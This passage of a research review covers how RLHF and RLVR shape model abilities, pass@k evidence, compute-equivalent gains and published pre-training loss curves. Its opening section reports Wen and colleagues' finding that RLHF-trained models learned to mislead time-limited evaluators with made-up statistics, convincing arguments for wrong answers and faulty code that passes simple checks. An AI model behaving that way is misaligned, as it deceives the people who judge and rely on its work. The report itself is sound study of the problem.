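Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied mistakes that are harder to notice than flattery. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and an evaluator with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

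For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model built from judgements on that task, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Their evaluators checked programs in a similar way, by trying a few simple cases.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
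|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators on the reading task became less accurate than random guessing.

After training, the reading models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. Incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

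Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The study used small models and gave evaluators little time. Evaluators with more time would probably catch more errors, but raters who label answers for RLHF are often short of time too.

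Here the human judgements themselves were wrong, whereas Gao and colleagues measured policies that drifted away from what the labels rewarded.

### How far the remedies help

The evidence for scaling RLHF is strongest for larger reward models. They delay over-optimisation and are better at finding flaws, but Hou and colleagues' results suggest that only a modest part of this improvement carries over to the policy. Making the reward model larger also doesn't by itself correct a mistake that most raters share.

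Collecting fresh labels after each round of training keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final quality by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Under these assumptions, the gains from separate rounds simply add, so four rounds that each stop at their peak would achieve four times the gain of one. Such growth can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Human tests do show a benefit from fresh comparisons, as in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment. But Shen and colleagues report that the variety of answers falls during training, and they see this as a limit on repeated rounds.

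A rubric tells the judge what to look for, usually as a list of requirements. Sharma and colleagues tried a very simple version by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Best-of-n sampling then gave less sycophantic answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified reward model, choosing from 4,096 answers, picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. A perfect judge did so about 25% of the time, because no truthful answer was available in those cases. The added request closed only part of this gap, and the results remained far from ideal.

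Chang and colleagues used a judge with a rubric in the instruction-following stage of Rufus-Air and saw no serious exploitation of the judge, though this task gave the model few chances to exploit it. The score on Multi-Challenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation, rose from 31.1 to 55.8. That gain reflects both the rubric and extra practice on instructions. Rubrics are also harder to write for open-ended requests.

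Giving the judge a correct answer to compare against helps too. In Shen and colleagues' runs, scores improved until about step 2,100 on tasks with an ordinary preference reward, until about step 2,800 on tasks where the judge had a correct reference answer, and throughout the run on tasks where a program checked the result. The tasks themselves also differed, so the step counts are only a rough guide to the effect of the reward.

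Some judges reason in writing before giving a verdict, and these studies offer indirect evidence for them. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 256 answers, then scored the chosen answers on two benchmarks. Arena-Hard's judge reasons first and has instructions to value helpful, relevant and concise answers, while AlpacaEval's judge just picks the better answer. On Arena-Hard, the 72-billion-parameter reward model's choices kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, its choices were best at 0.6 million pairs, and the scores mostly followed answer length.

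Either the reasoning or the clearer instructions could explain the difference, and these judges graded finished answers instead of training a policy.

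## Whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers adds new abilities

Rubrics, reference answers and judges that reason before scoring all make a reward depend less on how an answer looks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) goes further and replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is correct. RLVR is therefore a good test of why RLHF adds so little to what a model can solve. If an unreliable reward were the only obstacle, training with a reliable one should easily create new abilities.

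### A reward that checks the answer

In the standard version, the program returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. PPO or GRPO can optimise this reward, as they do in RLHF. Unlike a reward model, a program that compares two numbers stays equally accurate no matter how far the policy moves from the reference model, so many developers leave out the KL penalty.

Developers should also be able to optimise against such a program for longer before its scores become misleading, but there is little direct evidence for this. In ByteDance's experiments, scores kept improving for longer on tasks checked by a program than on tasks with a preference reward, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

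A checker can still mislead if it tests less than the developers care about. Code can pass a weak set of tests and fail in use, and a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) studied faulty reasoning with synthetic arithmetic problems, where a program can check every step. A solution counted as a success only if every step was right. By that measure, rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised first-try success by 4 to 5 percentage points on problems longer than any in pre-training.

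Right-or-wrong rewards also give no help on problems that the model always fails. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so if every answer in a group scores 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group of $G$ answers contains both a success and a failure, if each answer succeeds with probability $p$:

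$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With eight answers per group, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 7.7% for one it solves once in 100 attempts, and 0.08% for one it solves once in 10,000. The model therefore learns least from the problems whose solution would count as a new ability.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

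*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they were given up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

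The table shows one of their own training runs, which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The new problems are 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
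| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled first-try success and barely reduced success within 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised first-try success by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. Over those same steps, success on new problems within 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points. The reward was accurate throughout, so a faulty reward can't explain this. Five other algorithms, including PPO, scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems at 256 attempts, so none of them clearly beat the base model's 69.1%.

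An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

The training objective doesn't require such a loss. With a reward of 1 for every correct answer and $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which turns a success rate of 1 in 1,000 into 96%. Perfect optimisation would therefore raise the success rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves. Real training probably falls short because it reinforces whichever methods succeed in a small sample and, since all problems share the same parameters, this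 makes the model more likely to use those methods on problems that need a different one.

Yue and colleagues' other tests fit this explanation only partly. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved success at 128 attempts, as expected. But adding a small KL penalty, which should have protected rare solutions, lowered that success rate considerably. When they made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, this closed only part of the gap between the two. They leave open whether much larger training runs would eventually overtake the base model.

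The trained models solved few problems that the base models had missed. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had failed only one of those.

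For two of the AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. It was about as low as the perplexity of the base model's own more typical answers. This evidence is limited because perplexity is an average, which can hide a single decisive step that the base model would be very unlikely to take. If one token in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of one in a million, it would raise the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

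Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model repeatedly, it solved 91% of these problems within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. But it succeeded on 23.5% of single random attempts, so it had only narrowly missed most of them. The result is good evidence that training elicited existing abilities in school mathematics, but it can't show what training does for problems that a base model almost never solves.

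Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its scores on two mathematics tests rose, as other researchers had found before. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are correct, so training presumably reinforced the model's usual approach, which was already good. But similar training cut an OLMo 3 model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%. On their own, higher scores after RLVR are therefore weak evidence of new abilities, especially for the Qwen models that most of these studies use.

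### How far to trust pass@k

A correct answer among many attempts shows an ability only if the model reached it by reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. Guessing also favours base models over trained ones, because their answers vary more, and repeating the same wrong number doesn't improve the chance of hitting the right one.

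Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses. They removed the AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without showing any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. They then read, by hand, the successful solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 such problems, and the trained model to 4 of 6. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

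Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain why base models catch up, though the AIME sample is very small. Programming gives clearer evidence, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models caught up there too.

Failures are also hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues calculate that if 256 attempts at a problem all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A training run can easily make more than 256 attempts. When a trained model solves a problem that the base model failed 256 times, more sampling from the base model might have solved it too.

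Some tests also leave too little room for improvement. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of the competition problems in MATH500 within 256 attempts, so this test could hardly have revealed a new ability. Omni-MATH could have revealed one, because the base model failed almost a third of its problems.

Pass@k can detect new abilities in some cases. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by the much stronger R1. It clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. A weakness in the measure therefore does not fully explain why RLVR shows no such gain.

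### Tasks that begin at zero

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for new abilities in a task that the model could not have practised in pre-training. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots carrying strips of coloured tape, and invented a small programming language for it. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. These 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000, a much tighter limit than 128 failures on a single puzzle would give.

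Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward soon stopped rising, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 fully correct, but the training gave the model a better starting point. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

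This counts as a new ability by the standard of 128 attempts. The test puzzles were not in the training set, so the model had learned a method instead of memorising answers. But the jump came only after about 350,000 attempts (450 steps of 768 attempts each).

It's less clear how new the method was. Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles need reasoning unlike that of ordinary programming, but they also compare solving them to building finite-state automata, simple pattern-matching machines that computer science courses usually cover. The model may already have learned the idea, and then learned to express it in an unfamiliar language.

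The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, PREPEND, where rewarding partial success never led to a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial rewards, but only if those puzzles were closely related to the target puzzles. Practice on other pattern-matching puzzles led to success on HAS, but practice on similarly difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

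In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Each training problem covered one feature, such as gravity, moving boxes or multiple balls. After training, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

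Zhang and colleagues controlled the pre-training as well, so they knew exactly what data their models had been trained on. They pre-trained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. They checked every step of each solution, so a correct answer reached by luck didn't count.

| Test problems | Base model within 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
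|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | Better first attempts, no gain at 128 attempts |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Gain at 128 attempts after practice on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Gain at 128 attempts after practice on 11–14 operations |

The gains at 128 attempts reached 42 points when the practice problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training, but disappeared when they were too easy or much too hard. Zhang and colleagues recommend practising on problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but can solve if given many attempts.

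The models still needed some relevant examples in pre-training. In a second experiment, they had learned long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, and had to solve them in another, such as a school. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when simple problems in the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data. When they made up 1%, the models learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting.

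These results help explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion. Mathematics and programming are common in pre-training data, so a base model given many attempts can already solve most of what a short training run would teach it. Sun and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), which used prolonged training, as evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves. This fits the same pattern, because the gains they point to came on two-dimensional letter puzzles that the base model had been poor at solving.

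### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues did extend what models could solve in ordinary competition mathematics, but with help from a teacher model. They trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times to identify those it solved rarely or never. The teacher then wrote between 20 and 43 solutions to such problems. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on these solutions, then applied GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

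The average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a model failed all 256 attempts at a problem before training. After training, it solved the problem at least once in 226 of those cases. This count probably overstates the effect, because a second batch of 256 attempts from the untrained models would also have solved some of those problems. In addition, the count of 86 unsolved problems for one model doesn't match its published success rates, which imply 53.

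The average for ordinary RLVR combines very different results across models. RLVR lowered the Llama model's pass@256 on all three tests, by 10 to 18 points, but raised Qwen3-8B's on all three, by 5 to 24 points. The Qwen3-8B result seems to contradict Yue and colleagues, but the starting scores are suspiciously low. On the first attempt, Qwen3-8B solved no AIME problems, and a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions solved none from the 2024 test. Their answers may have been cut off or misread, in which case some of the improvement came from finishing or formatting answers properly.

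The worked solutions also added information that the models might never have found on their own, so these gains don't show what RLVR can do alone. Cai and colleagues compared only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full procedure, so the contribution of the worked solutions is unknown. Still, a few dozen examples per round are far fewer than DeepSeek-style distillation uses, and they may be a way to start reinforcement learning on hard problems with little data.

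### Partial credit and component skills

Clay and colleagues measured how common a behaviour must be before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. They used a deliberately simple task, in which a model had to produce one exact 14-word film quotation. They compared a reward for the complete quotation with one that also gave partial credit, based on how many single-character changes would turn the model's text into the quotation.

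| Model | Success before training | Reward for complete quotation | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 in 10,000 attempts | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit helped a lot when the model produced the quotation about once in 200 attempts, but it did not help when the model never produced it. The largest model failed completely, so size did not make up for the lack of a suitable starting point.

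Sun and colleagues' model also started without any successes, yet partial credit worked for it. This is probably because a factory program that passes more tests may already include part of the right method, while a text that shares more letters with a quotation doesn't necessarily give a model anything to build on. Sun and colleagues' model also practised on 742 related puzzles, so progress on one could help with another.

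Qu offers a way to predict such differences before training. Researchers count the base model's complete solutions and also test whether it can carry out each step separately.

If the model has the component skills and already produces complete solutions fairly often, RLVR should mainly make it more reliable, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues and Du and colleagues. If it has the skills but rarely combines them, RLVR can create an ability, provided that the model sometimes produces a complete solution or partial credit leads it to one. Zhang and colleagues' longer problems are an example, and the HAS puzzles probably are too. If the model lacks component skills, it needs more pre-training or worked examples first. That would explain why reinforcement learning failed in settings that pre-training had barely covered.

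Qu takes the list of component steps from people, programs or other models before looking at the trained model, so that nobody can fit the list to the result. Qu also checks a sample of the base model's correct answers for sound reasoning. If a model solves a task but fails tests of the task's supposed components, the list may be wrong, or the model may be using a shortcut or a memorised answer.

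The stages before reinforcement learning may also matter. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to pre-training checkpoints. This made the models more likely to succeed when given many attempts, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to narrow their answers. But Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also had no supervised fine-tuning, and their range still narrowed, so supervised fine-tuning can't fully explain the narrowing.

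All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most training runs described in detail lasted from a few hundred to about 2,000 steps. The experiments show that RLVR can create abilities under the right conditions, but they don't show how much it creates in the far larger runs at leading laboratories.

### What carries over to RLHF

The evidence for elicitation probably applies to RLHF too. Both methods learn from answers that the policy samples, so neither can reinforce a solution that never appears. If an accurate check mostly makes existing solutions more reliable in well-covered subjects, RLHF's less accurate reward is unlikely to do more. Few studies have directly tested RLHF with many attempts per problem. In Anthropic's 2022 programming experiment, RLHF modestly improved success at every number of attempts up to 100.

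Like RLVR, RLHF reduces the variety of a model's answers, but it has an additional reason to do so. RLVR rewards all correct answers equally, so perfect optimisation would keep their relative probabilities unchanged. RLHF would change them even then, because a reward model scores some correct answers higher than others.

The two methods differ most on problems that the model can't solve. If a model writes eight wrong proofs, RLVR gives all of them 0, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. A reward model gives them eight different scores, and training makes the highest-scoring proof more likely. Partial credit helped with the factory puzzles, and this helps too, but only if the highest-scoring proof is the closest to being right and not just the most convincing.

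For the same reason, the evidence for capability creation carries over poorly to training with a reward model. For hundreds of steps, Sun and colleagues' model had to learn from complete solutions that made up less than 1% of its attempts. If 1 attempt in 1,000 is correct, and a reward model gives high scores to all the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones, then in 100,000 attempts it would reward 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones. About 91% of the answers the policy learned to repeat would be wrong. An accurate checker would reward only the 100 correct answers.

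## How far reinforcement learning can stand in for pre-training compute

Making an existing ability more reliable can still be worth a lot of money. If a model solves a kind of problem on one attempt in ten and a developer wants nine in ten, the developer can apply reinforcement learning or pre-train a better base model, and will probably pick whichever is cheaper. Reinforcement learning then stands in for however much pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement, and that amount depends heavily on what the developer wants to improve.

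### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a unit for such comparisons, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique is applied to a model pre-trained with compute $C$, the gain is $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the estimated pre-training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score.

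The estimates are mostly lower bounds worked out from published results, not from new experiments. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. On those tests, the gain from fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

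| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost (share of pre-training) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, following instructions | Over 3,900 | About 0.31% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, some other language benchmarks | Over 130 | About 0.31% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, many language benchmarks | None | About 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt, SuperGLUE | Over 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
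| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained verifier, mathematics | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The first three rows describe the same training procedure. Depending on the test, it was worth either a several-thousandfold increase in pre-training or nothing.

The largest figure is the least informative, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose each tenfold increase in pre-training compute raises a score by $s$ points, and a technique raises it by $g$ points. Then

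$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = 10^{\,g/s}$$

If the technique adds 11 points on each of two tests, the gain is about 13 on the test where $s$ is 10 and about 4,600 on the test where $s$ is 3. The second gain is larger only because pre-training helps less on that test.

Human preference scores improve only slowly with more pre-training compute. A bigger GPT-3 is better at predicting what comes after a request, but it still often continues with more requests, so its answers don't become much more useful. The 3,900-fold compute estimate is so large because it comes from dividing by that small improvement. It mostly shows that pre-training alone is a very inefficient way to get a model to follow instructions, not that InstructGPT had the knowledge or reasoning of a model pre-trained with 3,900 times as much compute.

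Tests with right answers can have the same problem. OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to answer questions using a web browser, and used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. On TruthfulQA, this helped a 760-million-parameter model more than increasing its size over 220-fold, to 175 billion parameters. But larger base models do little better on TruthfulQA anyway, because they learn popular misconceptions along with everything else.

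Davidson and colleagues note that extra pre-training usually helps with many tasks at once, so a technique that matches five times the compute on one benchmark isn't equivalent to five times the compute overall. They also give no figure for techniques that let a model do something the bare model can't do at all, because there is no baseline for comparison. Measuring gains in equivalent compute therefore works reasonably well for techniques that draw out abilities a model already has, but not for those that add new ones, and whether reinforcement learning can add new abilities is the part of the claim about scale that most needs testing.

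### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures

Until late 2026, outsiders could rarely make such comparisons for leading models because laboratories seldom disclosed their pre-training losses. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that the many methods of modern AI are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He also proposed that laboratories use loss to set shared limits on how fast they advance.

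Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his own company's model losses. He was the first author of the 2020 paper on power laws for loss, and he still calls loss an excellent research tool. But he objected to using it as a limit, partly because it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

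The table pairs loss with score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The figures appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart).

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
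| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Losses are comparable only within a company, so a Claude loss of 0.279 cannot be called better than a GPT loss of 0.904.

Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than either but scored 12 points lower than o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

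From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rough rate, pre-training alone would have had to lower loss by about 0.062 to match o3's 22 extra points. OpenAI's loss was falling by only about 0.022 a year until early 2026, so this would have taken nearly three years at that pace.

However, this rate doesn't hold for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and a score of 176.4. Applying the GPT-4.5 rate to the difference in loss between GPT-4o and Astra predicts a score of 178, which is close, but that prediction includes no gain from reinforcement learning. If the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 simply added to it, Astra should have scored about 200.

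The index rose by about 19 points for each 0.1 fall in loss between o3 and Astra, compared with about 36 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. At the lower rate, matching o3's lead over GPT-4o would take a fall of 0.113 in loss, or about five years of progress at the old pace. The true figure may be larger, because Astra presumably had more reinforcement learning than o3 as well as a better base model.

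Neither figure converts into pre-training compute, because OpenAI's chart shows losses by date, and better algorithms and data also lower the loss without extra compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train, and Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to ability than loss.

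### What else changed between these models

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That is very likely right, but the figures don't isolate its effect.

o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer more or less directly. Part of the pre-training compute that o1 and o3 seem to save is therefore used when they answer instead. Loss doesn't measure this extra compute or its benefit. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists among OpenAI's points that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

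Reinforcement learning can shift a large amount of compute from training to use. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ operations. An answer with 10,000 tokens, including reasoning, takes about 2 × 10¹⁵. If the alternative were to spend another 10²⁵ operations on pre-training a model of the same size, the extra operations used for reasoning would match that amount after about 5 billion answers. A very popular assistant could reach that number within weeks. A laboratory that only wants to solve a few hard problems would never reach it, so reinforcement learning is a much better choice there.

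The training data probably changed too. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish everything they change between models, and better examples for supervised fine-tuning could explain some of the gains. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which had no separate reasoning mode, scored about 3 points higher than 3.5. Claude 3.7, which introduced one, scored another 7.6 points higher.

Little of this reinforcement learning was RLHF, which is the most important confound for the claim about RLHF. GPT-4o had already gone through preference training, so its score of 127 includes whatever RLHF contributed. o3 scored 22 points higher, probably mainly because it was trained on problems with checkable answers. The laboratories' figures are strong evidence that some kinds of reinforcement learning can improve results on a broad set of tests as much as a better base model would, but they are almost no evidence that RLHF could.

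The index adds some uncertainty. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same size as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model determines the size of each step. The post also notes that benchmarks depend partly on the models they measure. If newer tests favour long chains of reasoning with a single right answer, the index will favour models trained on such problems. The ranking of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 is fairly reliable because the gaps are large, but the exchange rates calculated from those gaps are only illustrative.

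### METR's reading of the loss curve

If the relationship between loss and ability were stable, a sudden change in how fast one improves would show up in the other. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found such a change in the published losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

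The capability index accelerated much less than loss did. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the acceleration in loss as roughly 4 to 10 times, and takes the mismatch as a sign that the conversion between loss and the index is unstable.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier acceleration in April 2024. The best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, at a time when OpenAI's pre-training loss was almost flat. The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning supplied most of the improvement in 2024 and 2025, and that pre-training has contributed much more since early 2026.

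The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a larger base model.

This reading depends on the curve having the right shape, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 900 nats. The loss per token is 0.90 if the passage is cut into 1,000 tokens but about 0.95 if it is cut into 950 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the chart understates the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change would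 probably not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. That data also comes only from OpenAI's own code, so a larger share of code in pre-training could lower this loss without helping the model predict ordinary prose.

Anthropic's losses offer a partial check because they come from a different company's data. They fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 2.4 times as fast, by about 0.043 a year, between April and November 2026, counting an unreleased internal model. The acceleration in 2026 is therefore probably real, but it may be much smaller than it appears from OpenAI's curve.

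Loss can also make a base model look worse than it is. Kaplan lists changes that could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning, such as a different learning-rate schedule at the end of training or an added training objective. This was one of his arguments against a limit, because a laboratory could report a poor loss at almost no commercial cost.

### Splitting a budget between the two stages

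In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pre-training and reinforcement learning to test how dividing compute differently affects the model, which comparisons of finished products can't show. They used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. (This is not the ByteDance team that studied RLHF data.)

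Researchers pre-trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on moves from human chess games. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning traces made of possible continuations and trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model earned a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was right. For four model sizes, they started reinforcement learning from checkpoints at many stages of pre-training, which gave 36 combinations of size and checkpoint.

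Reinforcement learning raised first-try success throughout, and the best share of compute to give it grew with the total compute budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. With a small budget, cutting pre-training short to leave more compute for reinforcement learning made the final model worse, because the extra reinforcement learning didn't make up for the weaker starting point.

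They summarised the results in one formula for first-try success:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the pre-training loss, and $f(L)$ is the success rate after a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{ref}}$. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute actually used for reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$ adds $g$ points to the success rate, where $g$ depends on the model's parameter count $N$ and the number of pre-training tokens $T$.

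The formula includes two effects of pre-training. Models with a lower pre-training loss had higher success after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount and 0.99 at the largest. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster, while model size made a smaller difference.

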